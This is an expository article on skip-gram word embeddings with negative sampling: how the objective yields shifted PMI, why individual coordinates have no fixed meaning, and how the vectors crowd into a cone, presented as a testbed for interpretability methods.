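# Skip-gram word embeddings with negative sampling as a test of methods for reading learned representations

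## How skip-gram with negative sampling turns text into vectors

Skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS) learns word vectors from running text alone. Each word in the vocabulary gets a vector, which is a list of usually a few hundred numbers. Words that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors, so the vector for "coffee" is close to the one for "tea" and far from the one for "engine". *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues at Google, 2013) introduced the method, which spread with a free program, word2vec. For some years, SGNS vectors were a standard input to software that classifies or translates text. Most of that work is now done with larger networks, which compute a new vector for a word in every sentence.

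SGNS is also still used to test methods for reading the vectors in which neural networks store what they have learned. Its training objective fits on one line, so researchers can work out mathematically what its vectors should contain. But the individual coordinates have no clear meaning. If the 17th coordinate of "coffee" is 0.31, nobody can say what that number measures. Researchers testing a method for finding meaningful directions in these vectors therefore know a good deal about what the vectors contain, but can't read it directly from the coordinates.

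Meaningful directions do seem to exist. Mikolov and colleagues took the vector for "Madrid", subtracted the one for "Spain", added the one for "France", and got a vector closer to "Paris" than to any other word. The difference between the vectors for a country and its capital is thus roughly the same for both countries, but it is spread across many coordinates.

### From running text to word pairs

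The method rests on the distributional hypothesis, an old idea in linguistics that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. A program slides a window along the text and pairs the word at the centre with each of the other words in the window. In the sentence "she drank a cup of coffee before work", a window of two words to each side of "coffee" yields four pairs: (coffee, cup), (coffee, of), (coffee, before) and (coffee, work). The program then moves on to "before" and does the same. It ignores the order of the words inside the window.

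One way to turn text into vectors is to count. Each word gets a row of counts, one for every other word in the vocabulary, and each number has an obvious label, such as "times seen near *cup*". *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (Kenyon-Dean, 2019) describes an early system of this kind, the hyperspace analogue to language from 1996, whose vectors had 140,000 numbers. Such rows are readable but unwieldy. SGNS compresses the same information into 50 to 500 numbers, which no longer have labels.

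The way word2vec pairs words affects what the vectors contain. For each centre word, it picks the window size at random between 1 and a chosen maximum, so nearer words are paired with it more often. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan point out in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* that, with a maximum of five, this amounts to counting an adjacent word fully, the next one at four fifths, and so on down to one fifth.

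Very frequent words get special treatment too. Nearly every noun occurs near "the", so another sighting of "France" beside "the" adds little, whereas "France" beside "Paris" is informative. The program therefore throws away some occurrences of frequent words at random. If a word makes up a fraction f of the text, it discards each occurrence with probability

1 − √(t / f)

where t is a threshold, typically around 0.00001. A word that makes up 5 percent of the text loses about 98.6 percent of its occurrences. One that makes up 0.01 percent loses about 68 percent, and a word at or below the threshold loses none. (The released code has a slightly different formula, which keeps a few more occurrences.) Mikolov and colleagues chose the formula by feel and found that it worked. On a billion words of news text, with 300 dimensions and five noise words per pair, it cut training from 38 minutes to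 14, while accuracy on analogy questions like the one about Madrid went from 59 to 60 percent.

The program deletes these words, along with words too rare to keep, before it forms the pairs, so a window of two can reach a word that stood four or five places away in the original sentence. In *word2vec Explained*, Goldberg and Levy (2014) suspect that this is part of why the deletion helps, because the window then includes more content words and the resulting similarities reflect shared topics more.

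### The objective and one training step

Every word gets two vectors, a word vector for when it is at the centre of the window and a context vector for when it is a neighbour of the central word. After training, most users keep the word vectors and discard the context vectors. Goldberg and Levy offer a reason for using two. Words seldom occur next to themselves, so the score for the pair (dog, dog) should be low. The score is the inner product of the two vectors, the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. If each word had only one vector, the score for (dog, dog) would be the inner product of that vector with itself, which can never be negative, so the score could not be low.

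The original skip-gram model used these scores to predict the neighbour from the centre word. This required turning the scores of all possible neighbours into probabilities that sum to one, so every step included a sum over the whole vocabulary, with a hundred thousand to ten million terms. Negative sampling replaces the prediction with a yes-or-no decision about whether a single pair came from the text or was made up, which takes much less computation.

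Write w for the word vector of the centre word and c for the context vector of its neighbour, with w·c for their inner product. The model's probability that the pair is real is σ(w·c), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For each real pair, training draws k noise words at random, with context vectors c₁ to cₖ, and pairs them with the same centre word. The objective for that one observation, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

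log σ(w·c) + log σ(−w·c₁) + … + log σ(−w·cₖ)

The first term grows as the real pair's score rises, and the others grow as the noise pairs' scores fall. Logarithms here and below are natural. Mikolov and colleagues recommend 5 to 20 noise words for small collections of text and 2 to 5 for large ones.

Without the noise terms, the training objective would have a trivial solution in which every word and every context has the same long vector. With all inner products at about 40, each real pair would have a probability of almost 1. Goldberg and Levy use this solution to explain why the noise terms are needed. Unless some pairs have to score low, the vectors need not differ.

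Training goes through the text pair by pair and nudges the vectors uphill on the objective. With a small step size η, the centre word's vector changes by

η · [ (1 − σ(w·c)) c − σ(w·c₁) c₁ − … − σ(w·cₖ) cₖ ]

so it moves toward the real neighbour's context vector and away from those of the noise words. The real neighbour's context vector moves toward w by η(1 − σ(w·c)) w, and each noise word's context vector moves away from w by the corresponding amount. As Kenyon-Dean counts them, k + 2 vectors change at each step, and w itself receives one pull and k pushes. The size of each movement depends on how wrong the current score is. A real pair that already scores 3 has a probability of about 0.95, and its pull shrinks to a twentieth of full strength.

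A made-up example in two dimensions shows the effect of one step. Let w = (1, 0), let the real neighbour have c = (0.5, 1), and let there be a single noise word with the context vector (1, −1). The real pair scores 0.5 and the noise pair scores 1, although the real pair should score higher. With η = 0.1, the word vector moves to about (0.95, 0.11). After the two context vectors are also updated, the real pair scores 0.62 and the noise pair 0.77. A few more steps on the same pairs would put them in the right order. In real training, billions of such steps pull the same vectors in different directions, and the result depends on where those pulls balance.

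Mikolov and colleagues drew each noise word with probability proportional to its frequency in the text raised to the power 3/4. This falls between drawing words in proportion to their frequency and drawing all words equally often, and it gave clearly better results than either. If one word occurs 10,000 times and another 100 times, plain frequency would draw the first 100 times as often, while the 3/4 power draws it about 32 times as often. They gave no theoretical reason for the exponent.

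### What the inner products converge to

Nothing in the objective says outright which quantity the inner products measure. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked it out, and the answer turned out to be a statistic that linguists had used for decades. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

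PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ] = log [ n(w, c) · N / (n(w) · n(c)) ]

Here n(w, c) is the number of times the pair occurs, n(w) is the number of pairs that contain the word w, n(c) is the number that contain the context c, and N is the total number of pairs. PMI is zero when w and c occur together as often as they would if they were independent, positive when they occur together more often than that, and negative when they do so less often.

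The derivation starts by adding up the objective over the whole text and collecting all terms that involve one particular pair (w, c). The pair occurs n(w, c) times as a real pair. It also turns up as noise. The word w is at the centre n(w) times, each time training draws k noise words, and if it draws them by plain frequency, each draw is c with probability n(c)/N. On average this gives m = k · n(w) · n(c) / N noise pairs. Writing x for the inner product w·c, the pair contributes

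n(w, c) · log σ(x) + m · log σ(−x)

to the total. Now suppose the vectors have so many dimensions that every inner product can take any value without disturbing the others. Then one can maximise each contribution separately. Its derivative with respect to x is n(w, c) · σ(−x) − m · σ(x), which is zero exactly when σ(x)/σ(−x) = n(w, c)/m. The ratio on the left equals e^x, so

x = log [ n(w, c) / m ] = PMI(w, c) − log k

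At the optimum, the inner product of a word vector and a context vector equals the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words minus a constant.

For example, suppose a small corpus yields N = 10,000 pairs, "coffee" is the centre word in 200 of them, and training uses k = 5 noise words.

| Context word | All pairs with it | Pairs with "coffee" | Expected by chance | PMI | Noise pairs (k = 5) | Best inner product |
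|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 100 | 20 | 2 | 2.30 | 10 | 0.69 |
| the | 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 100 | −1.61 |
| said | 400 | 2 | 8 | −1.39 | 40 | −3.00 |
| engine | 150 | 0 | 3 | −∞ | 15 | −∞ |

"Cup" and "the" occur beside "coffee" equally often, but only "cup" gets a positive value, because "the" occurs that often beside everything. Each value in the last column also corresponds to a probability in the yes-or-no question. During training, the pair (coffee, cup) appears 30 times, 20 as a real pair and 10 as noise, so the probability that it is real is two thirds, which is σ(0.69). A larger k lowers all these probabilities because it makes noise more common. It also gives training a better sample of the noise, a benefit that Levy and colleagues distinguish from the shift. The choice of k also has some effect on the shape of the whole cloud of vectors.

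"Engine" never occurs near "coffee" in this corpus, so the formula gives an inner product of minus infinity. Most pairs in a real vocabulary are like this, but the vectors don't blow up, because the logistic function flattens out. Only the noise term is left for such a pair, and it pushes the inner product x down with a force of m · σ(x), which shrinks as x falls. With the 15 noise pairs in the example, an inner product of 0 lowers the objective by about 10.4, compared with 0.7 at −3 and 0.1 at −5. Going below −5 gains almost nothing, so Levy and colleagues call the loss from settling for a value like that negligible. Methods that factorise the PMI table directly don't have this flattening, so they have to replace the infinities, usually by setting every negative entry to zero.

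The 3/4 power changes the formula in one place. The denominator of the PMI now contains the probability of drawing c as noise in place of its plain frequency:

w·c = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) Q(c)) ] − log k, with Q(c) = n(c)^(3/4) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *On SkipGram Word Embedding Models with Negative Sampling*, prove a general version for any noise distribution that can produce every pair in the text. (Their theorem fixes the inner products and leaves the vectors themselves open, as many different sets of vectors give the same products.) A little algebra shows what the exponent does. Compared with plain PMI, each product gains a quarter of log n(c), plus a constant that is the same for all pairs. In the example, "the" is ten times as frequent as "cup", so its products rise by about 0.58 relative to those of "cup", whatever the centre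 word. Rare contexts lose out by comparison. That is probably a good thing, since plain PMI has a well-known weakness for them: a context word that occurs only twice in the whole text, once of them next to "coffee", gets an enormous PMI with "coffee" on the strength of one sighting. Levy and colleagues carried the same smoothing over to methods that work directly with tables of counts and found that it helped there as well.

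### When there are far fewer dimensions than words

The derivation assumed that each inner product can vary independently, which is far from true in practice. Levy and Goldberg trained on 1.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and kept a vocabulary of 189,533, so the table of PMI values has about 36 billion cells. With 500 dimensions, the word and context vectors together contain only about 190 million numbers. The optimal value for each cell is still the same, but the vectors cannot reach all of these values at once, so training reaches a compromise.

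The formula gives the best value the objective could have, so we can measure how far the compromise falls short of it. Levy and Goldberg estimated this gap from a sample of ten million pairs. With one noise word, the trained vectors missed the optimum by 31.4 percent at 100 dimensions, 29.4 percent at 500, and 7.4 percent at 1,000. With five noise words, the figures were 39.3, 36.0 and 7.1 percent. At the sizes people normally use, then, "SGNS vectors encode PMI" describes the target of training, which the actual vectors only approximate.

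Which cells get the better approximation? Landgraf and Bellay (2017), in *word2vec Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling is a Weighted Logistic PCA*, give the cleanest answer. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds uncorrelated axes ordered by variance, and keeping only the first few of them gives the best approximation to a table of numbers with that few dimensions, where "best" means the smallest squared error. Logistic PCA does the analogous thing for data that record successes and failures. It looks for a low-dimensional table of scores which, passed through the logistic function, match the observed success rates. The two authors regroup the SGNS objective and find that it has exactly this form. The success rate for a pair is its share of real occurrences,

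n(w, c) / (n(w, c) + m)

with m again the expected number of noise pairs, and the weight of the pair in the fit is n(w, c) + m, the total number of times it turns up in training.

In the coffee example the weights are 30 for "cup", 120 for "the", 42 for "said" and 15 for "engine". If too few dimensions force an inner product one unit above its best value, the objective worsens by about 10.2 for "the", 2.9 for "cup" and 1.3 for "said". Training puts unavoidable errors where they worsen the objective least, so the vectors fit frequent pairs more accurately than rare ones. Frequent words carry extra weight even in pairs that hardly ever occur, because they are also often drawn as noise. Landgraf and Bellay think this is sensible. When two very common words occur together only once, that is strong evidence that one makes the other less likely, whereas a single joint occurrence of two rare words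 is weak evidence either way. GloVe, a rival method that fits its vectors to the logarithms of the counts, gives both pairs the same weight and leaves out pairs that never occur.

Some evidence suggests that the weighting affects which tasks the vectors do well on. Levy and Goldberg compared SGNS with an unweighted low-dimensional fit to the PMI table, using 1,000 dimensions for both. The unweighted fit did slightly better at judging how similar two words are. On grammatical analogies ("good" is to "best" as "smart" is to what?), SGNS answered 59 to 63 percent correctly, depending on k, and the unweighted fit 21 to 45 percent. Levy and Goldberg conjecture that SGNS did better because these analogies depend on common words like "the" and "had", which SGNS weights more heavily. The comparison cannot confirm this, because the unweighted fit also differed from SGNS in using a table with all negative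 values set to zero.

None of this quite explains why the vectors capture meaning. Words with similar PMI rows should get similar vectors, and words with similar meanings tend to have similar PMI rows, but this is only a plausibility argument. Goldberg and Levy asked the same question before their PMI result and answered, "We don't really know." The PMI result shows precisely which statistics of the text the vectors compress, but the match between those statistics and what people mean by meaning remains an observation about language.

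### What it means to read an axis

An axis is a direction in the vector space, and a word's coordinate on that axis is how far along it the word lies. The vectors come with one axis for each of their few hundred numbers, but any other direction could be used just as well. To read an axis, one sorts the whole vocabulary by coordinate and looks at the words at the top. If the list runs "espresso, latte, mug, brew, roast", the axis seems to relate to coffee. If it runs "walked, ate, sang, wrote, fell", the axis reflects the past tense. An axis is readable when its highest-ranked words share a meaning or grammatical role that a person can name.

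In a table of raw counts, each column corresponds to a single concept more or less by construction. For example, the column for "cup" ranks words by how often they occur near "cup". Kenyon-Dean states that the single elements of SGNS vectors do not correspond to single concepts.

Reading lists by eye is unreliable because people are good at finding a theme in almost any ten words, especially if they hope to find one. A fairer check came from research on topic models, programs that describe a collection of documents by a set of topics, each of them a list of words with probabilities. Users of these models had tended to assume that the topics make sense. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested this assumption with large-scale user studies, and one of the tasks was word intrusion.

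Mayhew (2013) describes the procedure in *Reading Tea Leaves*, a set of lecture slides that shares its title with Chang and colleagues' paper. The experimenter picks a topic at random, takes its five most probable words, and adds an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another. The experimenter then shuffles the six words and asks a person to spot the one that does not belong. Chang and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and compared three kinds of topic model.

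The test needs little change to work on word vectors. The top words on an axis replace the most probable words, and the intruder is a word that ranks low on this axis and high on another. In "latte, mug, carburettor, espresso, brew, roast", nearly everyone will pick "carburettor". If the top words have nothing in common, people can only guess, and they will be right about one time in six. The intruder must rank high on another axis because a word drawn from the whole vocabulary would often be an obscure name or a misspelling, which people could reject as odd without noticing any theme in the other five. Participants never have to name the theme, so an experimenter's skill at inventing labels cannot improve the score.

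## Why a single coordinate has no fixed meaning

Kenyon-Dean observed that the single elements of SGNS vectors match no concept, and the reason is mathematical. The training objective depends on the vectors only through the inner products of word vectors with context vectors. Many sets of vectors can have completely different coordinates but the same inner products, and the objective has the same value for all of them.

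### Different vectors with the same loss

Take any set of trained vectors and an invertible matrix A, which is a linear transformation that another matrix can undo. Multiply every word vector by A and every context vector by A⁻ᵀ, the transpose of the inverse of A. The inner product of a transformed word vector and a transformed context vector is

(Aw)·(A⁻ᵀc) = wᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀc = wᵀc = w·c

so every pair keeps its old score. The loss, which is the objective with its sign reversed, depends only on these scores, so it doesn't change either.

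A two-dimensional example shows how much freedom this leaves. Suppose two words have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and one context word has the vector (0.6, 0.9). People usually measure the similarity of two words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is the inner product divided by the product of their lengths. For these two words, the cosine is 0. If A multiplies the first coordinate of the word vectors by three, A⁻ᵀ divides the first coordinate of the context vectors by three.

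| Change to the word vectors | Word 1 | Word 2 | Context word | Scores with the context word | Cosine of the two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (0.6, 0.9) | 1.5 and −0.3 | 0 |
| Stretch the first axis threefold | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (0.2, 0.9) | 1.5 and −0.3 | 0.8 |
| Stretch the second axis threefold | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | (0.6, 0.3) | 1.5 and −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Rotate by 45 degrees | (0, 1.41) | (1.41, 0) | (−0.21, 1.06) | 1.5 and −0.3 | 0 |

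Stretching the first axis makes the two words look like near-synonyms, and stretching the second makes them look like opposites, but the loss is the same in every row.

*Revisiting Skip-Gram Negative Sampling Model With Rectification* (Mu, Yang and Zheng, 2018) gives a more drastic example. It applies a matrix containing an adjustable number ε to three well-separated word vectors, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). As ε approaches zero, the three vectors become almost parallel, but the loss does not change. At ε = ¼, the angle between the first two vectors has already fallen from 90 degrees to about 7.

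*Riemannian Optimization for Skip-Gram Negative Sampling* (Fonarev, Hrinchuk et al., 2017) separates training into two problems. The first is to find a good table of inner products, with a row for every word and a column for every context. The second is to split that table into word vectors and context vectors. The loss depends only on the table. With n words, n contexts and d dimensions, the vectors contain 2dn numbers, but a table built from them has only 2dn − d² degrees of freedom. The other d² are the entries of the matrix A, which the loss does not determine.

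### Rotations and distortions

The rotation in the table changes every coordinate but keeps the cosine at 0. All orthogonal matrices, including reflections, leave cosines unchanged because they preserve lengths and angles. Mu and colleagues call the resulting ambiguity innocuous, since the linguistic properties of word vectors depend mostly on lengths and inner products, and only orthogonal matrices preserve both. Any other invertible matrix distorts the arrangement of the word vectors and may change which words are neighbours.

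Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, count the dimensions of the transformations that leave the loss unchanged. Invertible matrices have d² dimensions, of which rotations account for d(d − 1)/2 and uniform scaling for one. Neither rotations nor uniform scaling affects cosines. The remaining d(d + 1)/2 − 1 dimensions change the cosines between word vectors, and so can change the result of a test based on them. For 300-dimensional vectors, 44,850 of the 90,000 dimensions are rotations, 1 is uniform scaling, and 45,149 alter the similarities between words.

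Neither kind of change can create or destroy a readable axis. An axis with direction u ranks words by the inner product u·w. If A transforms the words, the direction A⁻ᵀu ranks them exactly as u did before, for the same reason that the loss stays the same. So if some direction ranks "espresso, latte, mug" highest, some direction in every transformed version of the space does too. The transformation can move readable axes and, unless it is a rotation or a uniform stretch, can also change the angle between two of them.

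A single coordinate can be meaningless even when many directions in the space are meaningful, because the loss does not align those directions with the coordinate axes. A method has to find them from how the words are distributed in the space. Methods from factor analysis search among rotations of the given vectors, while independent component analysis (ICA) finds the same axes even if the vectors have first undergone an invertible linear transformation.

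### What the ambiguity means for evaluation

Researchers usually compare sets of word vectors by correlating their cosines with people's similarity ratings for pairs of words. Carrington and colleagues argue that the result may partly reflect luck. If two methods each have a huge set of equally good solutions and each returns one of them, the higher-scoring method may have returned a more favourable solution rather than learned more from the text. Someone who trains several times and keeps the best-scoring run is also searching through these solutions, perhaps without realising it.

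They took 300-dimensional word2vec vectors that Google had trained on 100 billion words of news and multiplied each axis by its own factor, using an optimiser to choose the factors to maximise the test score. This rescaling doesn't change the loss if the context vectors are divided by the same factors. The rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.700 to 0.797 on WordSim-353, a standard set of rated word pairs, and from 0.441 to 0.583 on SimLex-999, another such set.

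These gains are weak evidence of how good the vectors could be in use, because the optimiser adjusted 300 factors to fit 353 word pairs, using the same ratings that provided the score. Carrington and colleagues say that a real application would need cross-validation, which means choosing the factors on some pairs and testing them on others. But the gains do show that differences of several hundredths between methods, the sort that papers report as progress, are well within the range that the ambiguity allows.

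They also tried transforming the word vectors to spread them equally in every direction around the origin, which leaves only rotations undetermined. For word2vec, this lowered the WordSim-353 correlation to 0.645 and raised the SimLex-999 correlation to 0.475. So a mathematically natural choice is not necessarily the best one for similarity.

Carrington and colleagues drew 1,000 random matrices of each of two types and applied them to vectors from GloVe, which has the same ambiguity. Some of the distorted versions scored higher than the original, but the original was near the top of the range. This suggests that training does not pick arbitrarily among the solutions that fit its objective equally well. The evidence is fairly weak, because many of the random matrices shrink some axes almost to nothing, which would damage most vectors.

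### What training selects

The loss ignores every invertible transformation, but gradient descent does not. With step size η, a training step on one pair changes w to w + ηg·c and c to c + ηg·w, where g is a number that depends only on the inner product w·c. Suppose we rotate all starting vectors by an orthogonal matrix Q. The inner products stay the same, so g does too, and the new word vector is

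Qw + ηg·Qc = Q(w + ηg·c)

which is the old result, rotated. By repeating the argument, we find that the whole run comes out rotated by Q. Plain gradient descent commutes with rotation, and nothing in the steps themselves favours one set of perpendicular axes over another (apart from rounding errors).

The argument fails for a general invertible matrix A. The updated word vector is Aw + ηg·A⁻ᵀc, which equals A(w + ηg·c) only if A⁻ᵀc = Ac. This holds for every c exactly when A is orthogonal. Training that starts from stretched vectors therefore follows a different path than training that starts from the original ones.

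Let a be the coordinate of a word vector on some axis, and b the coordinate of a context vector on the same axis. A step on this pair changes both a² and b² by 2ηg·ab, plus a different term in η² for each. With small steps, the sum of a² over all word vectors minus the sum of b² over all context vectors therefore hardly changes during training, along any direction in the space. If all vectors start close to zero, this difference starts close to zero and stays there, so the word vectors end up about as spread out along each direction as the context vectors.

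This balance rules out the distortions. Stretching the word vectors threefold along one axis multiplies their sum of squares on that axis by nine and divides the context vectors' sum by nine, so the two no longer match. If the vectors use all d dimensions, only orthogonal matrices preserve the balance in every direction. In the limit of small steps and small starting values, training therefore removes the harmful ambiguity and leaves only the rotation open. Real training takes finite steps, and the calculation doesn't establish how far the balance drifts over billions of them.

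### Whether the starting values favour the original axes

The training steps work the same way under any rotation, so only the starting values could tie the result to the original axes. According to *Annotated Word2Vec* (vanechu, 2015), a commented copy of Google's code, the released program sets each coordinate of each word vector to a random number drawn uniformly between −0.5/d and 0.5/d, and sets all context vectors to zero. *Everything you know about word2vec is wrong* (2019) quotes a later version of the code with the same initialization.

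Strictly speaking, this initialization favours the original axes. The coordinates are uniformly distributed, so the starting vectors fill a cube, whose faces and corners point in different directions after a rotation. Coordinates drawn from a normal distribution would have formed a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation.

But the cube probably has very little effect on the trained vectors. With 300 dimensions, the starting word vectors have a length of about 0.017. A pair can have an inner product of 3 only if the lengths of its two vectors multiply to at least 3, so training has to make the vectors far longer. What training adds is also nearly round. The word vectors cannot move while the context vectors are zero, so each context vector first becomes a weighted sum of the starting vectors of the words it is paired with. Sums of many independent random numbers are close to normally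 distributed, so the cube's corners disappear. The word vectors then grow by adding up these context vectors.

The random draw still determines how the finished cloud of word vectors is oriented. A different draw gives a different orientation, so the 17th coordinate of one run need not correspond to the 17th of another, even if both runs have learned the same similarities.

With some optimisers, the path of training depends on where the axes are. vanechu's copy uses one step size for all coordinates, which starts at 0.025 and falls steadily as the program works through the text, but many newer training programs use methods such as AdaGrad and Adam, which scale each coordinate separately. AdaGrad, for instance, divides each coordinate of the gradient by the root of the sum of its squared values so far, including the current one. If the first gradient is (3, 4), plain gradient descent moves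 along (3, 4), but AdaGrad moves along (1, 1), about 8 degrees off. If the axes are turned so that the same gradient reads (5, 0), AdaGrad moves straight along it.

Optimizers such as Adam generally preserve the symmetry only for rotations that swap axes or flip their signs. After retraining SGNS with Adam, we therefore can't assume that the original coordinates are as arbitrary as any others. They may have a special role, but this argument doesn't show how strong it would be or whether it would make the coordinates easier to read.

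### Removing the ambiguity on purpose

Mu and colleagues remove the distortions by subtracting from the objective a penalty proportional to the sum of all squared coordinates of the word and context vectors. In the two-dimensional example, this sum starts at 5.17. Stretching the first axis threefold raises it to 20.85, while the rotation leaves it unchanged. Mu and colleagues prove that, if the vectors use all d dimensions, the best solutions under the penalty differ only by orthogonal matrices. Their proof also shows that these solutions have the same balance between words and contexts that small training steps produce.

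Mu and colleagues tested the penalty on about 128 million words of English Wikipedia, with 19,544 analogy questions. At 100 dimensions it made almost no difference. At 700, it raised the share of correct answers from 67.8 to 69.8 percent, and at 1,000 from 66.2 to 68.2 percent. A penalty four times as strong made the results worse than no penalty. They attribute the gain to the removal of the ambiguity, and the gain's growth with the number of dimensions fits that explanation. However, the penalty also shrinks the inner products, which can help a model that has too many parameters for its data. The experiment cannot separate the two effects. If ordinary training is already near balance, as the calculation above suggests, the shrinking may well account for most of the gain.

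Singular value decomposition can also produce balanced vectors without retraining. It writes the table of inner products as UΣVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and Σ contains one scale factor per dimension. Fonarev and colleagues use U√Σ as the word vectors and V√Σ as the context vectors, which divides the scale equally between them. They justify this choice by earlier experiments. UΣ has a clearer rationale, because it makes the inner product of two word vectors equal to that of their rows in the table, but it had done less well. When Carrington and colleagues tried different scale factors on vectors from an older method based on counts, even random factors did about as well as the singular values.

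All these solutions still leave the rotation free or settle it by convention. The free rotation causes a problem for statisticians who want to know how uncertain the vectors are. Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings*, draw many sets of vectors in proportion to how plausible each set is given the text, with a penalty like Mu's serving as the prior assumption. Since every rotated version is equally plausible, the draws for a single word spread over a shell around the origin. Reversing all the signs in a set also leaves it equally plausible, so a word's average vector is zero and carries no information.

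Yrjänäinen and colleagues fix some of the context vectors in advance, as many as there are dimensions, and require them to form an invertible matrix. They prove that this does not worsen the fit, because a suitable A can bring any solution into the required form. They also prove that it removes the ambiguity entirely, since two different solutions with the same fixed vectors always give different probabilities for some possible text. In practice, they first train an ordinary set of vectors, then hold the chosen context vectors at their trained values. The choice of words did not affect their results. Removing the ambiguity made the average of the draws a usable set of vectors, and in tests on film ratings this average predicted held-out data better than the single most plausible solution did.

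Fixing some of the context vectors can, in one sense, give the coordinates a meaning. If the context vector of "cup" is fixed at (1, 0, 0, …), that of "engine" at (0, 1, 0, …), and so on, then the first coordinate of every word vector is its inner product with the context vector of "cup", which approximates the PMI of the two words minus a constant. In the small corpus of the previous section, the ideal first coordinate of "coffee" would be 0.69. The coordinates now have labels, like the columns in a table of counts. But the choice of "cup" and "engine" was arbitrary, and a different choice would give different coordinates and different cosines between words. A solution can therefore be unique without being readable. To be useful to a reader, the axes would have to reflect groupings in the vocabulary that nobody put in by hand.

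### Why SGNS is a controlled setting

The ambiguity is a nuisance for people who compare word vectors, but it is useful for testing methods that look for readable axes. Such a test needs coordinates that aren't already readable, and we know why the original SGNS coordinates should be no more readable than randomly rotated ones. If a method produces axes with clear themes, they cannot simply have come from the original coordinates. Researchers can check this by rotating the vectors at random before applying the method.

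Rotating the vectors preserves all cosines, so their scores on similarity tests, and on analogy tests that use cosines, stay exactly the same. A method that only rotates the space can therefore make the axes readable without losing accuracy on these tests. If a method stretches the space or replaces the vectors with ones that have more dimensions, researchers have to measure any loss of accuracy separately.

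Skip-gram also gives each word a single vector, so a researcher can rank the whole vocabulary along an axis without first choosing which sentences to collect vectors from, as a modern language model requires. Training is fast enough to repeat many times and check whether the same axes come back. Fonarev and colleagues needed 20 minutes to train 500-dimensional vectors with the original program on the Wikipedia text that Mu and colleagues also used, with a vocabulary of 24,292 words. If a strange word turns up at the top of an axis, a researcher can search the training text for the reason. This isn't possible with the popular news vectors that Carrington and colleagues used, because Google released them without the text.

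When an axis fails to reappear in a second run, either the method or the training may be responsible. The symmetry of the loss is exact, but training stops short of the best possible loss, so two runs can differ by more than a rotation. Fonarev and colleagues found that, at 100 dimensions, the original program reached an objective of −1.68 billion, while their own method, which works directly on the table of inner products, reached a better value of −1.44 billion.

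SGNS gives each word only one vector, so "bank" has the same vector for rivers and for money, and even a perfect method would have to place it on both the river axis and the money axis. SGNS is also much simpler than the networks whose inner workings people most want to understand. Those networks often apply a function to each coordinate separately, which can give the coordinates a special role that they lack in SGNS. A method that works on word vectors may therefore fail on those networks or be unnecessary.

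The most serious gap is that nobody has a list of the true features. The PMI formula gives a target for every inner product, but no formula specifies which axes a good method should find in the resulting vectors, or how many. If a method returns 300 axes and people can name 200 of them, the other 100 may be noise or real regularities of the text that English has no word for. Nor can anyone count the features the method missed. Two methods could pass the word intrusion test with quite different sets of axes, and there is no list of true features to decide between them.

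## Why word vectors crowd into a narrow cone

In *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, Mimno and Thompson (2017) found that the word vectors lie to one side of the origin, in what they call a narrow cone, and the context vectors lie on the opposite side. Much of this arrangement comes from the noise pairs in training rather than from what the words mean.

### What the measurements show

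Mimno and Thompson trained 50-dimensional SGNS vectors on text8, a widely used extract from Wikipedia. They used a vocabulary of about 70,000 words, a window of five and five noise words per real pair. For comparison, they trained vectors of the same size with GloVe, a method based on counts.

Most words in any vocabulary are rare, so a plain average over the vocabulary is mostly an average of rare words. Mimno and Thompson instead drew 100 words from each of four frequency bands, from the 100 most frequent words down to those ranked below 5,000, and averaged these 400 vectors. They then took the inner product of each word's vector with this mean. The average of these products can't be very negative, because the mean is computed from the vectors themselves, but the products for single words could easily be negative. With SGNS, all the products were large and positive, and frequency made little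 difference. With GloVe, rare words pointed away from the mean. When Mimno and Thompson used the plain average over the whole vocabulary, the GloVe pattern reversed, with positive products for rare words and negative products for frequent ones, while the SGNS products all stayed positive.

The context vectors of SGNS had negative inner products with the mean of the word vectors, and almost all inner products between a word vector and a context vector were also negative. This seems odd at first, because the two words in a pair swap roles when the window moves, so one would expect the two sets of vectors to look alike. In GloVe, they are roughly noisy copies of each other.

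Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, measured the length of the mean vector for several sets of 300-dimensional word vectors. Dividing this length by the average length of a word vector gives an estimate of how narrow the cone is. The result is roughly the cosine of the angle between a typical word vector and the mean, but not exactly, because word vectors vary in length.

| Vectors | Average length of a word vector | Length of the mean vector | Ratio | Typical angle to the mean |
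|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram, Wikipedia | 2.32 | 1.25 | 0.54 | 57° |
| GloVe, web pages | 8.30 | 3.15 | 0.38 | 68° |
| word2vec, Google News | 2.04 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 70° |
| CBOW, Wikipedia | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 75° |

CBOW, word2vec's other training mode, predicts the centre word from its neighbours. In 300 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always within 10 degrees of perpendicular, so a cone that opens 57 degrees to each side is far narrower than chance would produce, though it would look wide in a drawing.

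The table also qualifies the contrast with GloVe, because GloVe vectors have a sizeable mean too. Mu and Viswanath averaged over 2.2 million words, nearly all of them rare, and Mimno and Thompson also found that the vectors of rare GloVe words align with the plain average. GloVe vectors can therefore have a nonzero mean without all lying on the same side of the origin.

### How the noise pairs push the two sets apart

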